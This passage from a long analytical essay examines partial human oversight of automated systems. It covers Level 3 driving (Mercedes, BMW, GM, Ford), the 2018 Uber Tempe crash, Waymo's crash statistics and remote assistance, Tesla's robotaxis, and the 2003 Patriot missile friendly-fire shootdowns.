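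The part of the rules that lets countries recognise each other's approvals cannot take effect before the end of January 2027, because a United Nations notice (2026) dated 30 July gives countries six months to object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had predicted that the rules would take effect within about a month.

### What Drive Pilot could do

Mercedes-Benz is the first and so far the only company to sell a Level 3 system in the United States. The system, Drive Pilot, debuted there in late 2023 on the S-Class and the electric EQS, according to InsideEVs. It worked only on certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph. EVMagz reports that it also needed another vehicle to follow and gave the driver ten seconds to take over. The subscription cost $2,500 a year, plus the price of the hardware (Jacobs, *Mercedes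 is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*).

Drive Pilot was slightly less restricted in Germany. It worked only on approved motorways in good weather, at first up to 60 km/h, but Mercedes later raised its top speed to 95 km/h. Before the launch, Fortune (2021) described it as mainly a system for stop-and-go highway traffic. An owner could read in a jam but had to drive once it cleared. S&P Global, a market analysis firm, puts the price of this kind of Level 3 equipment at €6,000 to €7,000.

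In January 2026, it emerged that Mercedes would leave Drive Pilot out of the renewed S-Class. Tobias Mueller, a company spokesman, said Mercedes did not want to offer a system with little benefit to customers, and that a better one would follow in two or three years. Mercedes told WardsAuto that it had also reassessed US regulations, which require it to certify a Level 3 system state by state. According to EVMagz, the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* blamed high costs, technical complexity and limited demand. Mercedes also had a supply problem, because it had ended its contract with Luminar, which made the laser sensors and later went bankrupt. Nobody in these accounts mentions drivers who failed to take over.

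Mercedes replaced Drive Pilot with MB.Drive Assist Pro, which it calls Level 2++. The new system handles city streets as well as highways, but the driver has to watch the road throughout. This is a strange remedy if the worry was handovers, because Drive Pilot let drivers look away at 40 mph and gave them ten seconds' notice, while the new system may give no notice of an error, at higher speeds or among pedestrians. Drivers are safe only while they watch the road as closely as Google's volunteers promised to and then didn't. The comparison is not entirely fair to Mercedes, because modern Level 2 cars monitor their drivers constantly, while Google's test cars apparently did so only with a recording camera.

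The hardware also suggests that the larger step is from Level 2 to Level 3. According to WardsAuto, turning the Level 2++ system into a Level 3 one would mainly require fully redundant steering, braking and power, so that the car can continue after a component fails. Because the driver is the backup at Level 2, Mercedes would have to add this redundancy to reach Level 3, well before it could remove the driver.

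### Why other carmakers withdrew

BMW has cited both safety and commercial reasons for holding back Level 3. In June 2021 it postponed Level 3 for its electric iX, citing safety concerns, as Fortune reported. It later sold a Level 3 system called Personal Pilot, which it is now dropping from the 7 Series. BMW's head of development, Joachim Post, said in March 2026 that demand was not yet high enough to make Level 3 profitable, and that BMW would return to it if a viable business emerged. Stellantis, which owns Jeep and Peugeot, shelved its AutoDrive programme in 2025 because of cost, the difficulty of validating the system and doubts about demand.

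The cost of validation is a different objection from the claim that drivers cannot take over, though it is partly a safety matter, because a company that cannot afford to prove its system safe should not sell it. In early 2026, a Reuters report carried by the insurance trade publication Carrier Management cited a McKinsey industry survey that put the cost of developing a Level 3 highway system at up to $1.5 billion. That is about twice the cost of developing a Level 2 system for city streets, which works in far more places.

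Even John Krafcik, who had explained Google's retreat by pointing to lost contextual awareness, now makes a mostly commercial case against Level 3. In the Reuters report, he said carmakers and customers who had tried it were finding that "the juice isn't worth the squeeze". Paul Thomas, the North American head of the parts supplier Bosch, doubted that Level 3 would ever make financial sense.

In the same report, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who studies automated driving, makes the technical objection. A Level 3 car has to recognise that it needs a human, give a warning and keep driving until the human takes over. He said this takes at least six seconds and probably much longer, by which time the car has gone "football fields down a road". He would rather see Level 4 under conditions broad enough to be useful. The figures from Regulation 157 support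 his description, since a car at 130 km/h covers nearly four football fields in ten seconds. They also partly support his preference, because a company that has built a car capable of all this has less left to do to reach Level 4 on the same road than the numbering of the levels suggests.

### Liability at the handover

S&P Global attributes much of the retreat to liability, which it says falls on the manufacturer at Level 3 and above and on the driver at Level 2. But the Reuters report cites a 2025 article in a Fordham University law journal that found it was still unclear who is responsible in a Level 3 crash.

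Liability is least clear during the handover. Suppose a car at 130 km/h issues a transition demand and crashes eight seconds later, with no response from the driver. Under Regulation 157 the system was still driving, which suggests the carmaker is liable, although a court might ask why the driver did nothing. Now suppose the driver looks up, takes the wheel after three seconds and hits a slower car two seconds after that. The driver was in control but had only 72 metres in which to understand the traffic.

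Regulation 157 requires a data recorder, which would help with the first question. It logs each demand to take over, the reason for it and when the driver did so, to within about a second. It cannot show whether the driver understood the situation. The regulation leaves the question of who pays to national law.

This gives carmakers a reason to prefer Level 2 whether or not it is safer. If a driver misses an error at Level 2, the manufacturer can point out that the driver was supposed to be watching, but at Level 3 it has told the driver that watching is unnecessary. A carmaker's retreat from Level 3 is therefore weak evidence that partial oversight is impossible there. The firms mostly went back to Level 2, which is also partial oversight but requires more of the driver and leaves the driver with more of the blame.

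### Who is going ahead

Ford plans to offer a Level 3 system for certain highways in 2028, as an option on its new electric platform. The first vehicle on that platform is a pickup that S&P Global (2026) expects to cost about $30,000. Doug Field, who leads Ford's work on electric vehicles and software, told Reuters that the company can start saving its customers time "immediately" and do so affordably. His argument holds even if handovers are imperfect, because an hour of free time on a long highway drive is useful even if the driver has to take over at each end. Honda, which sold a Level 3 car in Japan in 2021, has also announced plans.

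China cleared its first Level 3 car in December 2025. *Volkswagen cleared for Level 3 autonomous driving trials in China* (Vimal, 2026) reports that Volkswagen received permission in October 2026 for road trials in Hefei. The trials are meant to collect data, so they don't yet show that Volkswagen has found a market or solved the problem of handing control back to the driver.

General Motors rejects Level 3 but is building something that looks much like it. In October 2025 it announced a system for the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ that would let drivers read or watch videos on the highway, and Mobility Engineering's *GM Announces SAE Level 3 Autonomy and SDV Technology* classed it as Level 3. A year later GM said it would extend the feature to its big pickups and SUVs, which Claims Journal's *GM Targets 'Eyes-Off' Autonomous Driving for Pickups, SUVs* (2026) calls its best-selling and most profitable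 vehicles. At the same event GM's product chief, Sterling Anderson, said, "We are not developing L3 autonomy." Walford's *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* (2026) reports that Anderson argued that the SAE scale looks continuous but has a gap between systems that need a ready human and those that do not, and that GM intends to go straight to the latter.

That is the idea of a forced jump, from a company with a product to sell. Whether GM is making the jump depends on what the Escalade does when a driver ignores it. According to reports from 2025, the driver would take over for off-ramps and complex city streets. Anderson is right about the label if the car can always park itself safely when nobody responds; otherwise it is a Level 3 car under another name. The test vehicles have redundant steering, braking and power, which they would need in either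 case. GreenCars' *GM Plans to Bring Eyes-Off Driving to the Escalade IQ in 2028* notes that GM has not published all its takeover rules, and advises buyers not to take "eyes-off" as permission to sleep.

Anderson also seems to put the gap in the wrong place, at least for cars that meet Regulation 157. These cars need a ready human mainly to keep the trip going and to help after a severe failure, while a Level 2 car needs one to prevent ordinary crashes. The bigger change in what the machine must do alone comes between Levels 2 and 3, and Mercedes, BMW and Stellantis have found that change too expensive for now.

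### The missing crash data

None of this shows how often owners of Level 3 cars miss a transition demand or crash. Mercedes and BMW do not appear to have published either figure, or the distance their customers have driven with the systems on. The cars' recorders log every transition demand and every minimum risk manoeuvre, so a carmaker could estimate the share of demands that drivers missed by dividing the number of manoeuvres by the number of demands. A national study cited in a note in Regulation 157 suggests that 2,500 entries correspond to six months of use, or about 14 a day, so even a small fleet would produce a useful record of handovers.

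A proposal from April 2026, in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), would require manufacturers to report critical incidents to the authority that approved the car, which would have to share the reports with other authorities within 14 days. They would be shared through a secure database, so the public might still not see them. Crash rates will take longer to establish in any case, because a system that runs mostly in slow traffic and good weather covers few kilometres and has few chances of a serious crash, and the German carmakers are now removing such systems from their new models.

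## Robotaxis: taking out the safety driver

A robotaxi carries passengers at Level 4, with nobody in the driver's seat. Companies first test robotaxis with a safety driver, an employee who watches the road and takes over when the software makes a mistake. Safety drivers should be better supervisors than ordinary car owners, because watching is their job and they are trained to do it. Still, in March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was looking down at her phone.

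### The death in Tempe

A Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental software was travelling at about 44 mph through Tempe, Arizona, at ten at night. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructs the last six seconds before the collision from the car's data and a camera facing the driver.

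| Seconds before impact | Software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | No detection yet | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman 350 feet ahead and labels her a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Label switches between "other" and "vehicle"; predicted path stays clear of the car | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Label changes to "bicycle"; predicted path still clear of the car | Looking down |
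| 1.5 | "Other", partly in the car's path; software plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | "Bicycle", fully in the car's path; one-second hold on braking begins | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Hold ends; alarm sounds and a gentle slowdown begins | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | Switches off as the driver takes over | Turns the wheel |

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her label, it discarded her earlier positions, so it treated her as standing still or as moving along the next lane. Its designers had also not accounted for people who cross outside a crosswalk.

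Uber deliberately delayed emergency braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The software waited one second while it checked the hazard or the driver took over, but it gave the driver no signal that the delay had begun. If braking within the software's limits could no longer prevent the crash, the software sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently instead of braking hard to soften the impact. In Tempe, the alarm therefore sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman, too late for any driver to respond.

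A driver watching the road would not have needed the alarm. In a police test at the same spot, an officer could see a person with a bicycle from 637 feet away. The car was 107 metres from the woman when its radar first detected her. Braking at about 9 m/s², it could stop in about 22 metres. A driver who took 2.5 seconds to start braking would have used another 50 metres and stopped with about 35 to spare. The NTSB also concluded that an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The driver had enough time to stop but was not paying attention. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, and for 34% of the time the car was moving on this trip, she was looking down towards where she had put her phone.

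Uber had weakened its own supervision of the test cars. Until autumn 2017 it put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to label events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. A second person would probably have noticed a colleague watching a phone. Uber also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars interfered with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its braking switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

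When Uber returned to public roads in December 2018, after the crash, it supervised its cars more closely. It put two people in each car again, limited the driver to four hours at the wheel per shift, and installed a camera that chimed if the driver looked away for several seconds. It also got Volvo's emergency braking to work alongside its own software and removed the one-second hold. The Tempe crash is therefore weak evidence for a forced jump, because Uber had better supervision available and had chosen not to pay for it. But testing with this supervision was slow and expensive, with two employees in each car driving at up to 25 mph on a one-mile loop.

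### How Waymo emptied the driver's seat

Waymo gave up on handing control back to its customers after its 2013 test films. It used safety drivers for testing while it worked towards a car that did not need them, and it introduced that car gradually by limiting where it could drive. *The Handoff Problem (Updated)* (DSHR, 2026), a technology blog post, explains that Waymo's cars keep to carefully mapped routes after much practice there and always have a safe place to stop, much as an airliner always has an airport to divert to.

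To decide when a car was ready, Waymo needed an argument that didn't depend on years of driverless driving. It published its method in October 2020 (Waymo, 2024). The company examines each new version of the car at three levels: the vehicle's hardware, its driving behaviour, and the operations that support it. It sets acceptance criteria for the hazards at each level and checks the evidence against them before release. A safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence, then explains why the system is safe enough to use without a driver, and Waymo itself decides whether the car has passed.

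Some of the evidence comes from simulation. In one study, Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the human drivers with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo also uses simulated conflicts to compare its software with a sober driver who is looking at the hazard, a higher standard than the average motorist.

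The early road record was too short to prove much. Waymo's *First million rider-only miles* (2023) counts two collisions serious enough for a police report. Two crashes in a million miles is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate anywhere from 0.2 to 7.2. The national average for human drivers is about 3.3, so Waymo's cars could have been much safer than that or twice as bad. (How many failure-free miles it takes to prove a given rate is a general problem.)

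Driverless service expanded slowly at first and then very fast. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses the state's robotaxi services, issued its first permits for driverless passenger service in 2021. Across all companies, driverless passenger miles stayed below 10,000 per quarter until late 2022 and exceeded a million in the autumn of 2023, according to CPUC figures. Waymo's rides grew from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 a week in spring 2026, across ten cities.

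In December 2022 Waymo asked to run a paid service throughout San Francisco at all hours, with a fleet of any size and on roads with speed limits of up to 65 mph. The city's transport agency, SFMTA, objected to such blanket approval in its *Protest of Waymo LLC Tier 3 Advice Letter (0001)*. More recently, Waymo has argued that established operators should not have to file a new 30-day attestation each time they change their operating limits, because their cars already have experience on the road. That is reasonable when the change adds a few more streets of the same kind, but less so when it adds freeways or driving in snow.

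### The crash record

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with the crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo's crashes, against those expected | Reduction (95% confidence interval) |
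|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death or serious injury | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 against 58 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 against 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 against 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |

The crash counts are calculated from Waymo's published reductions, and the intervals from those counts, assuming the human rates are exact. The interval for serious injuries is the widest because it is based on only three crashes, but even its lower end is a very large reduction.

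The human rates come from a method used in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which covers Waymo's first 56.7 million miles. The method starts with police-reported crashes and total mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each county where Waymo drives most, because dense districts have more crashes. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes because, by a federal estimate, 32% of them are never reported to the police. Without that last correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%.

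Waymo produces these figures itself, but it publishes the underlying data, and outside researchers have reached a similar result. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the insurer-funded safety institute IIHS, found a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles. The institute counted only crashes that it judged serious enough to report to the police.

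A more substantial criticism is that the average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, speeding or driving old cars. Waymo says nobody has reliable mileage figures for sober drivers alone. The nearest substitute is a study of insurance claims, led by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo's collaboration. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than recent models driven by people, so the age of other people's cars does not explain much of the difference.

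The comparison has other gaps. It pools several years of software versions, so a recent decline in performance could take time to show. It does not cover freeways or snow, or adjust for the time of day. Waymo does not yet report deaths separately because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result.

The figures also omit some of the harm a stopped robotaxi can do. To match the way police records count vehicles, Waymo includes only crashes in which something touched its car. The figures therefore exclude a collision between two drivers swerving around a stalled Waymo, as well as any delay the car causes to an ambulance. This matters because a driverless car usually stops and waits for a person when its software can't determine how to proceed.

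### How remote assistance works

When a Waymo car's software cannot confidently interpret a situation, it sends a question to a remote assistance agent, who sees information from the car and replies with an answer or a suggestion. The software can use or reject the reply, and it steers and brakes the car throughout. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), agents only respond to requests and do not monitor cars continuously. In February 2026 about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43.

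A message takes about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and a US agent, and about 250 milliseconds for agents abroad. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a critical report on seven companies, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Such a delay matters much less when an agent is advising a stationary car, because the agent takes far longer to read the question. In one Waymo procedure that comes closer to remote driving, US staff can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph to leave a traffic lane. In February 2026 the company told Congress that it had used this procedure only in training, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

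Even slow advice from a remote agent can be wrong. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing. The car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" and an agent in Michigan answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, according to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Nobody was hurt, and five human drivers also passed the bus illegally.

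The car had been safe until a human intervened. Senator Markey's office uses the case to question the industry's assurance that its software would ignore dangerous advice. The doubt is justified, because software that needs a person to identify the bus's signals has little basis for rejecting the answer. The office is also concerned about agents abroad who have no US driving licence, but this agent was in Michigan, so moving every agent to the United States would not have prevented the mistake.

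### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but in some cases they also sent a request for an agent to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days and had not yet adapted them to the size of its fleet.

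This worked for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual level and agents fell behind. Cars waited at dark junctions for replies, adding to the traffic jams, and at 5:55 pm Waymo suspended the service. According to a regulatory filing (Waymo, 2026), 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After more than 96% of those stops, the car drove on by itself.

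SFCTA (2026), from the county transportation authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis that same evening, but it mistakes the number of stops for the number of cars. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so most crossings involved no long stop, even if every long stop happened at a dark signal.

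The city reported that people had to retrieve stranded cars by hand in at least 63 cases. It said Waymo vehicles delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and emergency staff once waited 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo therefore had too few people to answer the hotline as well as too few to respond to the cars.

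### What a tenfold surge does to a fleet

No company told Senator Markey's office how often its cars ask for help, so any calculation has to assume a rate. The average number of agents busy at once is

agents busy = cars × requests per car per hour × handling time in hours

Suppose a fleet has 800 cars in a city, each needing help twice an hour, and each request takes an agent 30 seconds. (Waymo says exchanges typically last seconds, according to techyes (2026).) On average, 13 agents are busy. The company has 20 on duty at a time, which is close to Waymo's ratio of agents to cars and leaves some slack for uneven demand.

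Now suppose the lights go out and every car needs help 20 times per hour of driving. By the same formula, the company needs 133 agents. The 20 on duty can answer 2,400 requests an hour, which keeps only 120 cars moving. The other 680 are stopped, most of them waiting in the queue. Stopped cars send no new requests, so the queue eventually stops growing, but it reaches that size in only about ten minutes.

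| Response to the surge | Requests per hour of driving | Agents on duty | Cars moving, of 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | 120 |
| Double the staff | 20 | 40 | 240 |
| Let cars pass dark signals without asking | 2 | 20 | Nearly all |

The San Francisco fleet did much better than the case in the first row, so either its requests rose by less or its agents had more spare capacity. Hiring is still a poor defence against an event that affects every car at once, because a company like the one in the example would have to pay more than a hundred people to sit idle until the next power cut.

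Waymo mostly chose the remedy in the last row. It can now mark a region as blacked out, and its director of product management, Chinmay Jain, told city supervisors that cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark traffic lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Internal alerts also warn staff when requests for assistance suddenly increase. When its remote staff could not keep up with requests, Waymo removed them from another decision. This was probably right for dark signals, which the cars had been crossing competently for hours, but it does not help with a surge of questions nobody has foreseen.

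In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that after the outage regulators should demand proof that Waymo can handle an earthquake properly. A power cut could also take down wireless networks, leaving the cars with no remote assistance, according to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a law school centre. Several companies told Senator Markey's office that their cars often pull over when their connection is lost or slow. That protects the passengers, but hundreds of cars doing it at once during an evacuation could block the streets.

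### Tesla's route

Tesla began by selling ordinary car owners software called Full Self-Driving, which they could use almost anywhere but had to supervise constantly, making it a Level 2 system. DSHR puts the number of customers at 1.1 million and quotes one of them, Raffi Krikorian, who used to run Uber's self-driving car division. He had used the software for three years when he felt the steering wheel jerk during a turn, took over and hit a wall, though his memory of the crash is hazy. His diagnosis is close to Bainbridge's: "We are asking humans to supervise systems designed to make supervision feel pointless."

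Supervised driving gives Tesla a lot of experience but a poor measure of how the car would do alone, because the crash record reflects both the software's errors and the driver's corrections. If drivers prevent 90% of the crashes the software would otherwise cause, the software alone would crash ten times as often as the supervised car. Waymo's driverless miles avoid this problem because no driver is in the car to correct the software.

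Tesla's robotaxi service, which uses the company's normal cars, has run in Austin since 2025 and had spread to five other cities in Texas and Florida by September 2026. DSHR, a severe critic of Tesla, wrote in March that the Austin service still had safety monitors and crashed six times as often as human-driven taxis. On 3 September, Tesla began offering rides in the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or brake pedal. The next day, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the Cybercab meets federal equipment rules, as Tesla had itself certified (Condon, 2026, *Feds open probe into Musk's steering-wheel-free taxis*). No crash prompted the investigation.

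Other federal investigations concern safety more directly. One examines the role of Tesla's self-driving software in several crashes in fog, sun glare and other poor visibility, including one that killed a pedestrian. Another covers dozens of incidents in which cars using the supervised software ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. A third is about why Tesla apparently failed to report crashes promptly. Investigators had not published conclusions in any of the three by early September, but the red-light cases suggest that at least some owners were not catching the software's errors in time.

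Tesla's remote staff can also do more than Waymo's. Tesla told Senator Markey's office that its staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 mph. At that speed, a car travels about 1.3 metres during a 300-millisecond delay, which is manageable on an empty street but less safe near a pedestrian. Tesla did not disclose its actual delay.

Tesla owners now supervise their cars' software for free, and providing the same sort of remote help for all the cars Tesla has sold would be expensive. DSHR estimates that Tesla would need almost 2,000 remote agents if these cars needed help as often as Waymo's, even if people used the software only 5% as intensively as a robotaxi fleet does. That estimate assumes Waymo has 2,000 cars. Using Waymo's own figure of 3,000 lowers it to about 1,300 agents, which is still a large workforce.

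### What replaced the safety driver

A safety driver has to notice an error while the car is moving and correct it within seconds. A remote agent usually responds to a request from a car that has already stopped, so a slow reply delays the trip but seldom causes a crash. This is why one agent can serve 43 cars, whereas a safety driver can serve only one. Remote support works only because the car can handle sudden hazards and reach a fallback state by itself. If the software does not detect an error, it sends no request and nobody corrects the error, as with a Level 3 car.

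The fallback state also has to be safe for people outside the car. When Waymo's cars stopped at dark junctions, their passengers were safe, but an ambulance could not get past. A car that can always get out of traffic before requesting advice can safely wait much longer for it than one that stops in the middle of a crossing.

Waymo could have kept a safety driver in every car, with a camera and short shifts as at Uber, but 3,000 cars would then need at least 3,000 drivers on duty instead of 70 agents. That is a strong commercial reason for a taxi company to remove them. It is harder to tell whether removing them also made the service safer, because Waymo's crash figures compare its driverless cars with ordinary motorists, not with the same cars under a safety driver. A safety driver might have prevented some of the 183 injury crashes, or caused others by grabbing the wheel.

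## The Patriot missile system's friendly-fire deaths in 2003

Patriot is a US Army system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. A robotaxi can usually stop and wait for advice, but a Patriot crew has to decide before an incoming missile lands, sometimes in about a minute. The crew has a working link to its launchers and can stop them from firing, yet during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen.

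### From radar track to launch

A Patriot battery's radar follows each object in the sky as a track. The computer classifies each track mainly by how the object flies, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery also sends a coded radio query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. Coalition aircraft over Iraq used an encrypted code, Mode 4, and a simpler unencrypted one, Mode 1. A missing reply counts towards a hostile classification, although it may only mean that a friendly aircraft's equipment has broken.

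The next step depends on the operating mode, according to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for the Army for more than 35 years. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises the engagement (human in the loop). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it (human on the loop). The crew can also abort a missile in flight. A U.S. Army manual lists a separate choice between automatic and manual identification.

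The engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s anti-missile system in which the computer controlled the battle once a human had authorized it. That suited Safeguard, which was meant to intercept the first missiles of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, where misidentification is much more likely. Hawley's main criticism is that Patriot's automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which the crew can influence an engagement.

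When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army's guidance to crews was not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic against Iraq's Scud missiles because engaging a ballistic missile was too fast and complicated for a person to direct step by step. Despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army left the war confident in the system and then reduced its crews' training and experience.

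### The Tornado

At 2:48 am local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the descent matched a Patriot battery computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the screen showed the battery's crew a missile coming straight at them. The battery received no reply to its IFF (identification friend or foe) query. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired. Their missile killed the pilot, Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, and the navigator, Flight Lieutenant David Williams (Ministry of Defence, *Operations in Iraq*, 2003).

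The crew had very little information that could have contradicted the screen. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. Nobody had loaded the Mode 1 IFF codes. The Tornado's own IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, which the cockpit may not have displayed, so the airmen did not know to follow the procedure for aircraft without IFF. The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were also very broad, covering missiles from all over the world instead of only those Iraq was known to have.

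The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US investigators found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, and had not been negligent.

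The British summary describes the launch as the crew's decision, while Hawley treats it as a failure of automatic operation. The crew could have held fire in either mode, and a minute was probably long enough for the error to show. Of the five conditions for supervision, only understanding clearly failed. Waiting was also dangerous in a way it seldom is for a driver or a remote agent, because if the symbol had been right, an incoming missile might have killed the crew while they waited.

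### The F/A-18

On 2 April, a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy as he flew an F/A-18 from near Karbala back to the carrier Kitty Hawk. There are two accounts of how the launch happened.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) relays Central Command's summary of the shootdown. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also labelled the jet's path a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the supposed missile was aimed at the battery itself. The matching reports left everyone "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered two missiles launched.

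In Hawley's account, nobody at the command centre meant to fire yet. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted to check each target again before firing, so they had batteries keep their launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode. When radar interference put a false ballistic missile track on the screen, the officer in charge ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor, which carries its own seeker, homed in on the F/A-18.

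Hawley's version explains how operators could mistake a jet for a much faster missile, which the official summary does not. It also makes the agreement between the batteries less reassuring, since two radars affected by the same interference are hardly independent sources. Neither account includes how much time the crews had.

Hawley and Central Command also differ over blame. Hawley says that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not aborted the missile in flight, a judgment Hawley considered hindsight. Central Command said that no disciplinary action was warranted. Both accounts can be true if nobody acted on the recommendation.

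The standby order shows how badly designed partial oversight can add danger. It was supposed to give humans another decision, but it turned a routine instruction to prepare into an instruction to fire.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot a substantial success against its intended targets. Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight clear successes and one probable success. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile.

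wrong engagements per friendly sortie = 2 ÷ 41,000, or about 1 in 20,500

wrong engagements as a share of all engagements = 2 ÷ (2 + 9), or about 18%

Patriot left 99.995% of friendly flights alone, but nearly a fifth of its engagements were against friendly aircraft. The first figure is rough because some aircraft passed several batteries and others may have passed none. An operator who sees a missile symbol needs to know how often such symbols are right. Real missiles were so few that even very rare errors made the symbol much less trustworthy, although an operator could reasonably conclude from long experience that the computer hardly ever misjudged an aircraft. The published reports do not give the number of false tracks that crews rejected, so nobody can calculate from them what share of false tracks the crews caught.

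The task force identified three shortfalls. Mode 4 IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air-defence systems shared so little data that a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic, and its operators had learned to trust the software. This approach was designed for heavy missile attacks. The task force recommended more human oversight and control.

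### Hawley on training and trust

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane asked Army researchers how crews could be vigilant at the right moment after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, who took part in the resulting study, was not surprised that Patriot had shot down friendly aircraft. He had written a paper in 1992 on the risks of automating air defence, and an Army investigator later told him that he had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq in that paper.

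Hawley found that the Army had trusted the system naively and trained its crews mainly in rote drills. Crews could carry out a procedure correctly without being able to tell when it was the wrong one. Automation had given them less to do from moment to moment but more indicators to watch. He argues that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. In his experience, officials often considered little more than a person's presence at the console enough for "positive human control" of a weapon.

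Hawley also doubts that training can solve the whole problem. He calls reliable supervision of a complex automated system an unreasonable expectation in many respects, and describes a "dangerous middle ground" where the machine still needs people at critical moments but people are bad at stepping in. This is close to the claim that partial oversight can be worse than either extreme. But he doesn't recommend removing the crew. He wants operators with real expertise, who practise on difficult cases and learn from experience when to trust the machine.

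His account is personal. The Army had ignored his warnings, and he naturally gives them a large role. But the Defense Science Board reached much the same conclusion about trust and automatic operation.

### More human control, at a price

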